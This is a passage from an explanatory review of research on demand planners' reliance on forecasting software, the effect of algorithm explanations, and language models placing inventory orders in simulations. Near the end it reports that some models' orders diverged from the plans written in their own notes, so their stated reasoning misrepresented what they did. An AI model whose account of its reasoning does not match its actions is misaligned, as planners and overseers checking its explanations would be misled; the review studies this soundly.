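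Planners at the food, medicine and household-goods manufacturers may also have relied too much on their software, since they left some poor forecasts unchanged. But nobody knows how many of these forecasts they had looked at.

Large company failures are difficult to interpret without knowing what the software recommended. Suppose a shoe company orders 15,000 pairs and has to write off 5,000. Its software may have recommended 15,000 and everyone accepted, or it may have recommended 10,000 and an optimistic sales director raised the order. The write-off would be the same, although the company may have trusted its software too much in the first case and too little in the second. The first case is overreliance only if someone had evidence against the order, and the authority and time to change it. A public explanation that blames "the system" is weak evidence without the original recommendation,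 especially since it also spares the managers who approved the order.

### Losing the ability to notice a mistake

Planners can also stop noticing bad recommendations because they no longer know how to do the work themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm that stopped using software to manage its fixed-asset accounts. The automation had seemed effective, but once it was gone, employees' loss of skill became apparent and disrupted their daily work.

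*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a later case study (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), explains how this can happen unnoticed. As an organisation relies more on automation, workers pay less attention to what the software is doing, to keeping up their skills and to checking the results. As their skills weaken, they find it harder to see that anything is wrong. Both studies concern accounting work, so they show how demand planners might lose their skills but not how often they do.

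*AI and Worker Learning* (2024) reports a large randomised trial at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company whose gig workers collect customers' shopping. Workers with an AI tool picked items faster and caused fewer refunds, but they learned less from repeating the task. The tool interfered less with learning among workers who already had more experience of the task. When workers lost the tool, their performance dropped at first, but they then learned faster, which may let them catch up.

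Planners might take much longer to recover than grocery pickers, because a picker can practise dozens of times in a shift, while someone who forecasts a product monthly gets twelve results a year. A planner who has never forecast without software may also have no skill to regain. But the Instacart results suggest that companies should let new staff practise before they depend on a tool, since experience seemed to protect learning.

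### Why is there so little evidence?

There is much less evidence on overreliance in supply chains than on excessive overriding. Researchers can study overrides by comparing the software's number with the planner's. When a planner accepts a recommendation, there is only one number, and it doesn't show whether the planner checked it. Company records also seldom show what the planner knew, so researchers usually can't distinguish a bad forecast that the planner should have rejected from one that nobody had reason to question.

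The field experiments do not fill this gap. The trials at the car-parts retailer, for example, measured the value of the changes merchants made, but could not show which other changes they should have made.

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence, because researchers control both the advice and the information participants have. In the five experiments in *Algorithm Overdependence*, consumers accepted inferior recommendations because they believed that algorithms had more expertise in the subject. People can also follow good software too closely by giving its advice the same weight every time, even when they have valuable information that the software lacks. But laboratory participants have no customers or colleagues to warn them, so they may overrely on advice at a quite different rate from planners.

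A company could collect the missing evidence with little effort. Each month, it could choose 20 products at random and ask planners to write down their own forecast, and any news behind it, before they see the system's forecast. After a year it would have 240 cases. If the planner knew something important in one case out of ten, about 24 cases would show whether planners still used what they knew after seeing the system's forecast.

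## Do explanations change what people decide?

A large equipment manufacturer had software that recommended which spare parts to stock. It showed planners how the software worked because it expected them to follow the recommendations more often as a result. The software reached planners in more than 80 country organisations, and their feedback suggested that they appreciated the openness. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), who had developed the software, acknowledge in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* that this feedback did not show whether planners followed more of the recommendations.

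People use the word "explanation" for at least four different things:

| Kind of explanation | What it might look like for the cattle medicine |
|---|---|
| Reason for one forecast | Sales will reach 130 packs because of the March promotion |
| List of inputs | The software uses past sales, price and season |
| Description of the method | The forecast is the average of the last ten months' sales |
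| Record of past accuracy | Over the past year, the forecasts missed by 16 packs on average |

An explanation can lead planners to accept more forecasts, or to choose better which ones to accept, without making the final forecasts more accurate. Suppose a system always forecasts 100 packs, which is right except in promotion months, when demand is 130. If an explanation persuades the planner to accept every forecast, the forecasts for promotion months are still 30 packs too low. If it instead leads the planner to change only those forecasts, it has improved the choice of when to accept. But if the planner raises them to 170, the final forecasts miss by 40 packs instead of 30.

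### Splitting the difference

People who have their own forecast and an algorithm's often settle somewhere in between. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one form of this habit naive advice weighting. The person averages the two forecasts, using the same weight every time:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

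Here w is the weight a person gives their own forecast. The habit is naive because the person uses the same w whether or not they have valuable private information.

Suppose w is 0.5 and the algorithm forecasts 100 packs of the cattle medicine. In March, the planner knows that a promotion the algorithm has missed will add 30 packs, and correctly forecasts 130. The average is 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 100 = 115, which is 15 packs too low because the planner relied too much on the algorithm. In April there is no promotion and the algorithm's 100 is right, but the planner forecasts 120 because two good weeks looked like a trend. The average is 110, which is 10 packs too high because the planner relied too little on the algorithm.

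Changing w only moves the error from one month to the other. March is right and April is 20 packs too high when w is 1, while April is right and March is 30 packs too low when w is 0. If one month in five is like March and the rest are like April, a planner who uses a w of 0.5 misses by 11 packs on average, and one who accepts every forecast misses by 6. The company would therefore be better off if the planner never intervened, even though the planner has useful information.

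In the first online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight each time, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Practice may not teach people to make better use of the information they are given. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes a 1996 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach, some of them with temperature data. Those who had the data noticed whether temperature was a good or a mediocre guide to sales, but they did not use it as well as they could have, and they gave it no more weight over time.

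### Telling people what the algorithm already uses

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which inputs the algorithm considered, an approach they call feature transparency. Prediction error fell by 25%, even though participants still couldn't see how the algorithm worked.

A list of the algorithm's inputs lets a planner check whether it already accounts for a piece of news. Feddersen retells an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a statistical model predicts who will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg can safely overrule the model, but only because broken legs are not among its inputs. Such a list could have helped the grocery retailer's planners, who added the effect of hot weather to forecasts that already included it.

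The list also shows planners when the algorithm is relying on the same facts they are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. If a planner and a program both forecast high demand because last month's sales were high, their agreement is only weak evidence that the forecast is right.

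The third experiment tried to stop people from averaging at all. Balakrishnan and colleagues steered participants towards departing from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, and prediction error fell by 34%. The rule this implies is:

final forecast = algorithm's forecast + effect of private information

For the cattle medicine, this gives 100 + 30 = 130 in March and 100 + 0 = 100 in April, both correct. The mistaken forecast of 120 no longer occurs, because the planner doesn't make a full forecast to average with the algorithm's. The 25% and 34% come from separate experiments, so the difference between them only roughly indicates how much this step adds. The rule is safe only for someone who knows the algorithm's inputs and so avoids counting a promotion twice.

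The participants were not working planners, and news at work is often vaguer than "this promotion will add 30 packs". Feddersen describes a 2011 experiment by Goodwin and others in which people persistently acted on rumours that gave only the direction of a change and were right 62.5% of the time. Suppose a planner hears a rumour that demand for the cattle medicine will rise by 30 packs, and demand falls by 30 whenever such rumours are wrong. The average effect is then 0.625 × 30 − 0.375 × 30 = 7.5 packs, so a planner who adds the full 30 makes an adjustment four times as large as the rumour justifies.

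A list of the model's inputs can also mislead if the data behind it is incomplete. For example, the list may include "promotions" even though nobody has entered this month's promotion. But the list takes little work to provide, because one list covers every product the model forecasts. A planner with 350 SKUs can read it once instead of reading 350 separate reasons every month.

### Longer and more confident reasons

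If the software explains its forecasts, the wording of the explanations might influence people as much as their content. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, tested this with 116 business students in Turkey. Each student saw 30 graphs of supposedly real stock prices, each with a forecast for the next week, a range meant to contain the actual price 95% of the time, and a written explanation. The students could change the forecast, the range or both.

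The explanations were either short (one to one and a half lines) or long (four to five lines). Some were confident, with words such as "certainly", and others were tentative, with words such as "may". One short, confident explanation was that a government subsidy had raised the price and that the price would drop.

The length and confidence of the explanations did not affect how students changed the forecasts. Students in each of the four groups changed between 41% and 45% of the forecasts, and by similar amounts. The wording had a small effect on the ranges. Students who read long, confident explanations changed the width of the range by an average of 13.7%, compared with about 16% to 17% in the other groups. For the cattle medicine, a 95% range would run from about 61 to 139 packs, so the average change in width would differ by less than three packs between any two groups.

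Acceptance was much more closely related to whether students found an explanation useful. The researchers asked 47 of the students to rate each one, with these results:

| Student's rating of the explanation | Forecasts changed | Mean error of the final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 19.8% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 16.0% |

Gönül and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on the information value of explanations rather than their length or tone. This is sensible advice, but the table does not prove that better explanations would reduce errors. A student who already doubted a forecast may have called its explanation misleading for that reason. Some graphs were also harder to forecast, which could have raised both the errors and the students' doubts.

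The explanations were also fictitious. The researchers had generated the price series artificially and forecast them with exponential smoothing, so no subsidy had ever affected a price. Students who accepted a forecast because the subsidy sounded convincing did so for a reason unrelated to how the forecast was made. A company that judges explanations only by how many forecasts planners accept could end up rewarding plausible stories, which would work just as well for a bad forecast as for a good one.

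Every student in this experiment received some explanation, so it could not show whether having one makes a difference. Gönül and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lawrence and others that did examine this. It used technical explanations of the forecasting method and why it was suitable, and managerial explanations of what the forecast meant. Both kinds increased acceptance and made people more confident.

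### Charts of what drove the forecast

Software often explains a machine-learning forecast with a feature-importance chart instead of a written reason. The chart ranks the inputs by their influence on the forecast. SHAP, a common method, calculates how far each input moved the forecast up or down from a baseline prediction.

*From XAI to Stories* (2026), which examines the quality of explanations that language models write from such figures, contains an example for weekly sales. The baseline is about 235,000 euros. The level of promotion adds about 7,000, the previous week's sales 4,000, a public holiday 3,500 and the season 400. Sales in earlier weeks lower the forecast to 242,700 euros, which is 7,700 above the baseline. A planner who reads the chart sees several causes for a difference that is less than half the model's typical error of 16,800 euros.

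The ranking can also depend on which model the company uses. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared seven models that predicted which of two modes of transport a shipment would use. Models with similar accuracy often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, with an average overlap of 0.44 between their top five. The charts did identify inputs that the models relied on, since removing those inputs made predictions worse about four times as fast as removing inputs at random. So a chart can describe a model correctly and still be a poor guide to the market. If the company switches models, the input shown as the main cause of demand may change even though customers are behaving as before.

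Feddersen came closest to testing such charts on demand forecasts. Online participants adjusted forecasts of real Walmart sales using one of three designs. The first showed only the forecast. The second also showed the trend, weekly cycle, yearly cycle and event effects that add up to the forecast. The third showed the same components and let participants adjust each one.

Suppose the forecast for Saturday's ice cream is 60 tubs, made up of 40 for the trend, 8 for Saturday, 7 for summer and 5 for a local event. Someone about to add a few tubs for the weekend can see that the forecast already includes them. In the experiment, showing the components reduced harmful adjustment and made adjustments less varied. But when participants could edit the components, their adjustments varied widely and did the most harm overall. One likely reason is that people who can edit four numbers have four chances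 to react to noise instead of one. Participants' responses also suggested that this much detail can overwhelm untrained people.

As of 2026, there seem to be no experiments that show working planners a feature-importance chart and record what they then forecast or order. The broader evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of tasks where people choose between set options, as a buyer does when deciding whether to keep or drop a part. AI predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI predictions alone.

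If performance is normally distributed, a gain of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, while a gain of 0.52 would move them to about the 70th. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prediction. The gain from explanations was also larger in weaker studies:

| Risk of bias in the study | Gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
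|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| High | 0.28 | Yes |

Haag found no significant difference in effect between three kinds of explanation: charts or lists of important inputs, examples of similar cases, and statements of what would have to change for the model to predict something else.

These results look weak compared with the 25% reduction in error that Balakrishnan and colleagues achieved by naming the algorithm's inputs. The studies used different measures, so the sizes are not directly comparable, but the purpose of the explanation may also matter. Participants in the Balakrishnan study had to decide whether to correct a prediction for information the algorithm might not have. Someone with no private information has nothing to check against the list of inputs, and can only judge whether the algorithm's reasoning sounds right.

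People can also notice a flawed recommendation without an explanation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Wang and others (2025) in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm. People and algorithm together did better than either alone in every condition, whether or not people saw the algorithm's rationale. The benefit was larger when people overrode the algorithm because they had spotted inconsistencies in its output.

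### When people understand the method and use it less

Describing the forecasting method can backfire, especially when the method is simple. Haubitz and colleagues asked 509 online participants to forecast demand for ten products, using a graph of each product's sales over the last ten periods. Participants then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. They earned more for accurate final forecasts.

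The researchers gave three groups the same advice but different information about it. The first group learned only that the advice came from an algorithm. The second learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. The third learned that it was a neural network and received the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. The weight on advice measures how far people moved towards the algorithm's forecast, and equals 1 − w in the formula for naive advice weighting.

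| What participants learned | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Mean error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm made the forecast | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111.2 |
| It was a simple average | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135.0 |
| It was a neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 106.8 |

The people who understood the algorithm best used it least, and their error was 21% higher than that of people who received no explanation. People who received the neural-network explanation gave the advice more weight, but the small improvement in their accuracy could have been due to chance. Anyone who had accepted all ten forecasts would have had an error of 66.2 units.

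The average was the best possible method here because demand varied at random around a fixed level, but many participants apparently thought it was too crude. The researchers asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how suitable the algorithm's complexity was for the task. For each point they rated it below "appropriate", participants gave its advice about 15 percentage points less weight. Those who thought the algorithm was too complex used its advice about as much as those who thought it was appropriate.

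In *Keep It Mystic?*, an earlier experiment by the same team (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues), explaining a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm also improved participants' understanding but reduced both their use of its advice and their performance. The team later published its work on simple and complex algorithms as a set of laboratory experiments in *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022).

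Haubitz and colleagues warn managers that revealing simple methods can do more harm than good. But their participants had no private information, so it was always best to put 100% weight on the advice, and anything that increased acceptance could only help. They leave open what happens when the person and the algorithm each have information the other lacks.

In that situation, a planner needs some of the information that put these participants off. A planner who learns that a forecast is the average of the last ten months can tell that it doesn't include next month's promotion. That planner might then correct more forecasts in promotion months, which would help, but might also mistakenly accept fewer in ordinary months. A company could avoid part of this problem by listing the forecast's inputs without describing the formula, though nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of explanation.

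### Showing people the algorithm's record

A record of past accuracy should be the most useful explanation for deciding how much to trust a forecast. McKinley and colleagues found that planners respond mainly to performance. Planners can learn about performance without a formal score. In a 2020 study by De Baets and Harvey, cited by Haubitz and colleagues, people relied more on good forecasting models than on poor ones, though still less than they should have.

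But people do not always accept a system with a good record, as Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments showed. Gönül and colleagues describe two older experiments in which students ignored a system's good advice even though they were paid for their results and could see that the system was outperforming them.

Information about people's own performance may work better than explanations, as it did in the hiring experiment by Dargnies and others. Making the algorithm transparent had little effect in that experiment, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. At Zara, adding a figure from each manager's own past sales to the pricing screen also seems to have raised acceptance of the recommendations.

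A planner also cannot tell from a single accuracy figure which forecasts to change. Suppose the software misses the cattle medicine's demand by 16 packs on average. If one month in five has a promotion, the average miss could be 12 packs in ordinary months and 32 in promotion months. A planner who sees only the overall average may change forecasts all year, but seeing both figures would give them a reason to concentrate on the promotions.

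### Asking people whether they like the explanation

Haubitz and colleagues note that most earlier research on transparency measured trust, perceived accuracy or appreciation without checking whether people used the advice. Explanations can affect opinions and decisions differently. In a 2008 study they cite, by Cramer and others, explaining why a system had recommended a work of art made people accept more of its recommendations but did not increase their general trust in the system.

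People's preferences are a poor guide to what will help them. When Haubitz and colleagues surveyed 450 operations-management students, 94.9% wanted to know how an algorithm worked. Students in the same class also chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm. The algorithm ranked parts by value for their weight and added them until it reached the limit, and this method gave the best answer in every round. Students who were told how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often than those who were not.

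Feddersen's participants were most satisfied with the design that showed no components, although showing the components reduced harmful adjustments. A company that chose between the designs by satisfaction survey would therefore have picked the one with which people were more likely to make the forecast worse.

Work on explanations for demand planners has not yet closed this gap. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning* (Zhu, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of explainability for planners without technical training. The definition could help designers, but it is not a test of anyone's decisions. Case Western Reserve University's *Forecasting with Clarity* describes students who rebuilt a global manufacturer's demand forecasts with models that show the influence of prices, regions and seasons. The university reports that this changed how managers used the forecasts,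 and that "interpretability creates adoption", but gives no figures for what managers decided before and after. The students also changed the forecasting models and their inputs, so any change in managers' decisions might have come from different forecasts rather than from the explanations.

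## What changes when the advice comes from a language model?

Unlike a conventional ordering program, a language model can take into account that swimsuits sell poorly in November, so a planner may have less private information to add. The model's written reasons may also help the planner notice what the advice leaves out. In a study published in February 2026, Baek and colleagues examined both possibilities, using 1,320 simulated ordering problems and then a classroom experiment with 69 people.

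### The game and its ordering rule

In the inventory game, a player manages the stock of one product for up to 50 periods. Each period, the player sees the current stock, the orders on the way, past demand and sometimes a date and product description, then places an order. Each unit sold earns a fixed margin, each unit left over costs a fixed amount to hold, and customers who find an empty shelf buy nothing. The player starts with five periods of history and a promised delivery time, which may be wrong. The game reports full demand even after a stockout, unlike real stores' sales records, which leave out the demand that went unmet.

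The conventional rule orders up to a target stock level:

target = (L + 1) × average demand + z × √(L + 1) × standard deviation

L is the promised delivery time in periods, and z rises with the cost of a shortage relative to the cost of holding stock. For the cattle medicine, average demand is 100 packs with a standard deviation of 20, the delivery time is one month and z is 0.674, so the target is about 219 packs. If the company has 40 packs in stock and 100 on the way, the order under the rule is 79 packs. The rule would cap each order at about 133 packs.

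If the carrier loses the 100 packs, the rule still subtracts them and orders 79. Someone who knew about the loss would order 179, or 133 under the cap.

### Combining the rule with a language model

Baek and colleagues compared four ways of using the rule and a language model with no person involved. Their main results come from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They scored each player by dividing its profit by the profit from meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, which no real player could achieve. Losses count as zero.

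| Method | All 1,320 cases | Invented demand, reliable delivery | H&M products, reliable delivery | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Rule advises, model orders | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Model estimates demand, rule calculates order | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

Overall, the model advised by the rule scored 21% more than the rule alone. More than four-fifths of that gain came from the 440 cases with unreliable delivery, in which each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The model could infer that an overdue order was lost. For the H&M top, the rule ordered nothing because it was still counting the missing shipments, while the model ordered 210 units. But a company could correct much of this error without a language model by programming its ordering software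 to stop counting overdue shipments.

When deliveries were reliable, the best method used the model to estimate demand and the rule to calculate the order. The model was good at detecting lasting changes in demand. When demand rose steadily, the combined method scored 0.791, compared with 0.626 for the rule alone. When demand only varied at random around a fixed level, the rule alone scored 0.802 and the model alone 0.653.

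The model fell behind in steady conditions partly because it mistook noise for trends, as planners do. In one case, demand averaged 100 units with a standard deviation of 25. After a period with demand of 145, Gemini recorded a "demand regime shift" in its notes and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. A planner who read only the model's confident account might well have agreed with it.

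The results also depended on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast performed similarly to Gemini, scoring 0.514 when given the rule's recommendation. GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 under all three methods that used it, barely better than the rule alone.

### Do language models share people's ordering biases?

Gemini's orders also hardly responded to costs. When a missing unit cost as much as holding a surplus one, an ideal player would have had stock left over in about half of the periods. When a missing unit cost 19 times as much, the figure would have been 95%. Delivery delays made these exact figures unattainable, but a good method should still hold more stock when shortages cost more. The rule had stock left in 47% of periods in the first group of cases and 60% in the second, while Gemini on its own had stock left in 74% and 76%.

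In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) found a related weakness in three older models when they repeated a well-known experiment from 2000 on newsvendor orders. People in the original experiment had ordered too close to average demand. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, and each unit sold for 12 francs. The best order was 225 when a unit cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9 francs.

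| Who ordered | Average order when 225 was best | Average order when 75 was best |
|---|---|---|
| People in the 2000 experiment | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

The GPT models did about as well as people when margins were high and much worse when margins were low. At a unit cost of 9 francs, an order of 75 earns about 114 francs on average and an order of 134 earns about 46. An order of 175, close to GPT-4's average, loses about 84. The models often justified such orders as a "balance" between the risks of shortage and surplus, but the two have very unequal costs.

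The models also reacted more strongly than people to the latest result. After the largest misses, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand figure in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on which costs came first, while people did so in 17% to 38%. Demand in one round did not help predict demand in the next, so these changes could only add noise.

Liu, Chen and Zhong conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture, because they persisted when the prompt included the formula for the best order. But their own figures show that two models came close to the best order in one version with the formula, where demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. On average, GPT-4o's order was within about one unit of the best one and GPT-4's was within 13, while LLaMA-8B's was as much as 123 units too low. The higher demand also changed the task, so the formula may not fully explain the two models' accuracy.

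Giving a language model a formula may not be enough in a longer inventory game. Baek and colleagues described the formula for an ordering rule to Gemini and showed it the resulting order. When Gemini made the final decision, it still had stock left in 67% of periods when shortages were cheap and 74% when they were expensive. Its orders followed the costs more closely when the rule did the final calculation. A planner given an order by a language model should therefore check that the safety margin suits the product's costs, even if the demand forecast looks sensible.

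General knowledge about a product also doesn't guarantee a good order. In *LLM-SAA* (2026), four language models generated possible demand figures for 300 items, and an optimisation program turned these into newsvendor orders. Averaged over a wide range of costs, the orders were about as good as a random baseline's, but they were much better at the least favourable costs, so the models' knowledge helped avoid very bad orders.

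### Adding a person

In the classroom experiment, participants played the game with three H&M products: swimwear, a blazer and a pair of trousers. The researchers randomly assigned a different arrangement to each product, so each participant used all three arrangements. In the first, participants saw the rule's recommendation and chose the order. In the second, they also saw the language model's recommendation and its written reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders, and participants could send it written guidance every four periods. Some participants did not finish, which left 187 completed games.

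| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the rule | 0.466 |
| Model advised by the rule, no person | 0.482 |
| Model advised by the rule, with occasional human guidance | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the rule and the model | 0.534 |

People who saw the model's advice and made the final decision did best. They scored significantly higher than people who saw only the rule's advice, and higher than the model on its own. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not have chosen these comparisons after seeing the results.

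The experiment does not show whether the model's figure or its reasons helped more, because participants always saw them together. The difference matters because there is evidence that explanations often add little to a good prediction. Adding a group that saw only the figure would have answered the question.

The model did no better with occasional guidance from participants than it did alone. Participants had to describe what they wanted in words, which the model then had to turn into quantities for the next four orders. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a better model or more frequent guidance could change the result.

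A person and a machine show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. To measure this, the researchers compared the combined score with the better of the two separate scores. They calculated both figures for each product and then averaged them across products. The combined score averaged 0.534 and the better separate score 0.484, a gain of 10.2%.

Participants in the condition that Baek and colleagues call "human alone" could see the rule's recommendation, and nobody played without any software. The 10.2% is therefore the benefit of adding a language model to a system that companies already have. This figure is useful to a company with replenishment software, but it is not a comparison with unaided judgement.

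### Who gained from the model?

People using a model can score higher on average than either the model or the people alone, even if no individual beats both the model and their own unaided judgement. Suppose the model alone scores 0.5, and that without it half of the participants would score 0.4 and half 0.6, which also averages 0.5. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average rises to 0.55, although each person has only matched the better of the model's score and their own.

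To find out whether some people really exceeded both, the researchers would ideally have seen the same person play the same game with and without the model. They could not, because someone who has played once knows what demand will be. Instead, they compared different people and calculated the smallest share who must have benefited. For any score t:

share who benefit ≥ share at or below t without the model's help − share at or below t with it

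The researchers replaced each score in the first group, who worked without the model's help, with the model's own score if that was higher. Suppose 20% of this group then score above 0.5, compared with 60% of the people who had help. At least 40% of people must then have done better with help than both they and the model would have done alone. The researchers tried every value of the threshold t, which is 0.5 in this example, and used the one that gave the largest difference between the two groups.

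| Product | Smallest share who benefited | 95% confidence interval | Average gain over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% | +0.048 |
| Blazer | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% | −0.012 |
| Trousers | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% | +0.022 |

The average gains here are smaller than the overall gain of 0.050 because this comparison is stricter, using the better baseline for each person instead of for the whole group. Only the gain for swimwear was statistically significant. For the blazer, at least 30% of people seem to have benefited, but the average gain was slightly negative, so others must have done worse than the better of their own judgement and the model's.

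The lower bounds are also uncertain, because with roughly 20 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a largest difference of 10 to 20 percentage points, even if the model's help has no effect. The evidence that many people benefited is strong for the swimwear and weaker for the other two products.

### The trousers that never arrived

The trousers are the clearest example of people correcting the model. Each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving, which the rule did not account for. The model sometimes detected a lost order and sometimes followed the rule's low recommendation. In the later periods, participants consistently ordered more than the model proposed. In the arrangement where participants occasionally guided the model, one told it that "in-transit inventory is inaccurate", and others told it to order more.

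The model had the same delivery records as the participants and could draw the same conclusion from them, but it did so unreliably. Participants also departed from its advice after sudden changes in demand, and ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and language models add value through the same kind of reasoning, and that they help each other because they do not always make the same mistakes.

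If so, the benefit of a human check depends on how often the model and the planner make the same mistakes. Suppose the model misses 20% of lost orders and the planner, working independently, also misses 20%. Together they miss 4%. If the planner instead misses half of the orders that the model missed, because the model's explanation sounds convincing or the clues are equally hard for both, together they miss 10%. A planner may still catch some errors as the model improves, but the remaining mistakes may be the ones that people find hardest to spot.

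The participants were students in a class, who played voluntarily and could not call a supplier. Working planners may have private information that would make them more useful, but they may also have hundreds of products and less time for each. The experiment also covered only three products, one with an extreme delivery problem. It is good evidence that people can improve a language model's orders, but not a reliable estimate of how much they would improve them in a company.

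### What newer models get wrong

AI companies have since released much stronger models than those Baek and colleagues tested. In November 2026, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* reported how well 16 recent models ran a simulated business that bought fresh produce for its customers. A fixed buying rule made $6,412 a quarter. Only three models did better on average: GPT-6 Astra with $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon with $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 with $7,275. The weakest, GPT-6 Luna, lost $8,667.

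The best models can therefore beat a simple rule without human help, by up to 21% in this simulation. But their orders did not always match their notes. After broccoli had been out of stock for seven straight days, GPT-6 Astra recorded the shortage in its notes and planned a modest increase. It then kept ordering much less than suppliers offered, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers replayed such episodes with the orders planned in the notes, profit rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales.

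The models' words and actions also differed when customers bought less because of earlier shortages. In their notes, the models linked falling orders to their own failures to deliver in 69 of 323 simulated quarters, but they protected all six customers within three days in only 12. A planner who approves an order after reading a sensible explanation could miss this kind of mistake, so the explanation is useful only if the planner also checks that the quantity follows from it.

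### A supply chain run by language models

Some researchers have gone further and replaced every human decision in a simulated supply chain. In the beer game, a training exercise from MIT, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next in line. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks. The game usually produces a strong bullwhip effect, with orders swinging most at the factory.

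In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a *Harvard Business Review* article of December 2025, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language model. Their best arrangement used Llama 4 Maverick and had costs 67% lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 undergraduates. In their later paper, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), they raised the reduction to 80% with a small reasoning model, Qwen-3 4B.

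These best results overstate how well the models play, because the models had help that players in the standard game do not get. A central program gave all four models data on customer purchases, which only the retailer normally sees. The models also had a budget limit that stopped them from placing panic orders. Without any of this help, GPT-5 mini's costs were still 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. An older model, GPT-4o mini, had costs about twice as high as the students'.

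The budget limit alone cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling the models the current week's customer demand lowered costs too, but the more advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied. A company that gives a language model every report its planners use may therefore get worse advice.

The later paper also examined how much results varied when the same models played the game 30 times with identical demand and instructions. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644, more than the students' average. Even Qwen-3 4B's worst game cost 2,847, against an average of 1,585. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for the way small differences between runs grow as orders pass up the chain and as the weeks go by.

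The researchers asked the model for 10 or even 100 answers to each ordering decision and used the most common one, but the orders still varied widely between runs. They attribute this to faults in how the model orders, such as overreacting to a backlog, which recur across the repeated answers. Training the model further on simulated supply chains made the results more reliable, as did limiting extreme orders.

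A language model can give different advice for the same inputs, which changes what a planner can learn from experience. A conventional rule is consistent, so a planner who has found where it goes wrong can watch for that mistake. A language model may handle a late delivery well on Monday and the same problem badly on Thursday. A good record still means that the model's advice is usually good, but it is weaker evidence about the next order than a conventional rule's record would be.

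It also makes single demonstrations hard to interpret. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, published by the software firm happily.ai, describes a beer game in which agents directed by Claude Opus 4.8, working in isolation from one another, ran up 2.6 times the costs of human teams. One such game, whatever its result, is little evidence of whether people or agents perform better.

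### What companies let the agents do

By late 2026, companies were using language models as agents, which can take actions in other software as well as give advice. Most public accounts of these agents come from the firms that sell them or from the trade press. *Multi-agent AI systems are taking over supply chain execution* (Daws, 2026) describes companies moving from forecasting dashboards to groups of agents that carry out the work.

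*Agentic AI Cuts Supply Chain Costs at Microsoft and Dow* (Blake, 2026) gives narrower examples than its title suggests. It reports that Microsoft has more than 25 agents in its own supply chain, with tasks that include detecting freight errors and preventing shortages, and that Dow, the chemicals company, uses agents on freight invoices. It also mentions savings, but as a secondary account it is weak evidence of their size. Staff can check an agent's work on an invoice much more easily than they can check an order for next month's demand, because they can compare the invoice with the agreed rate.

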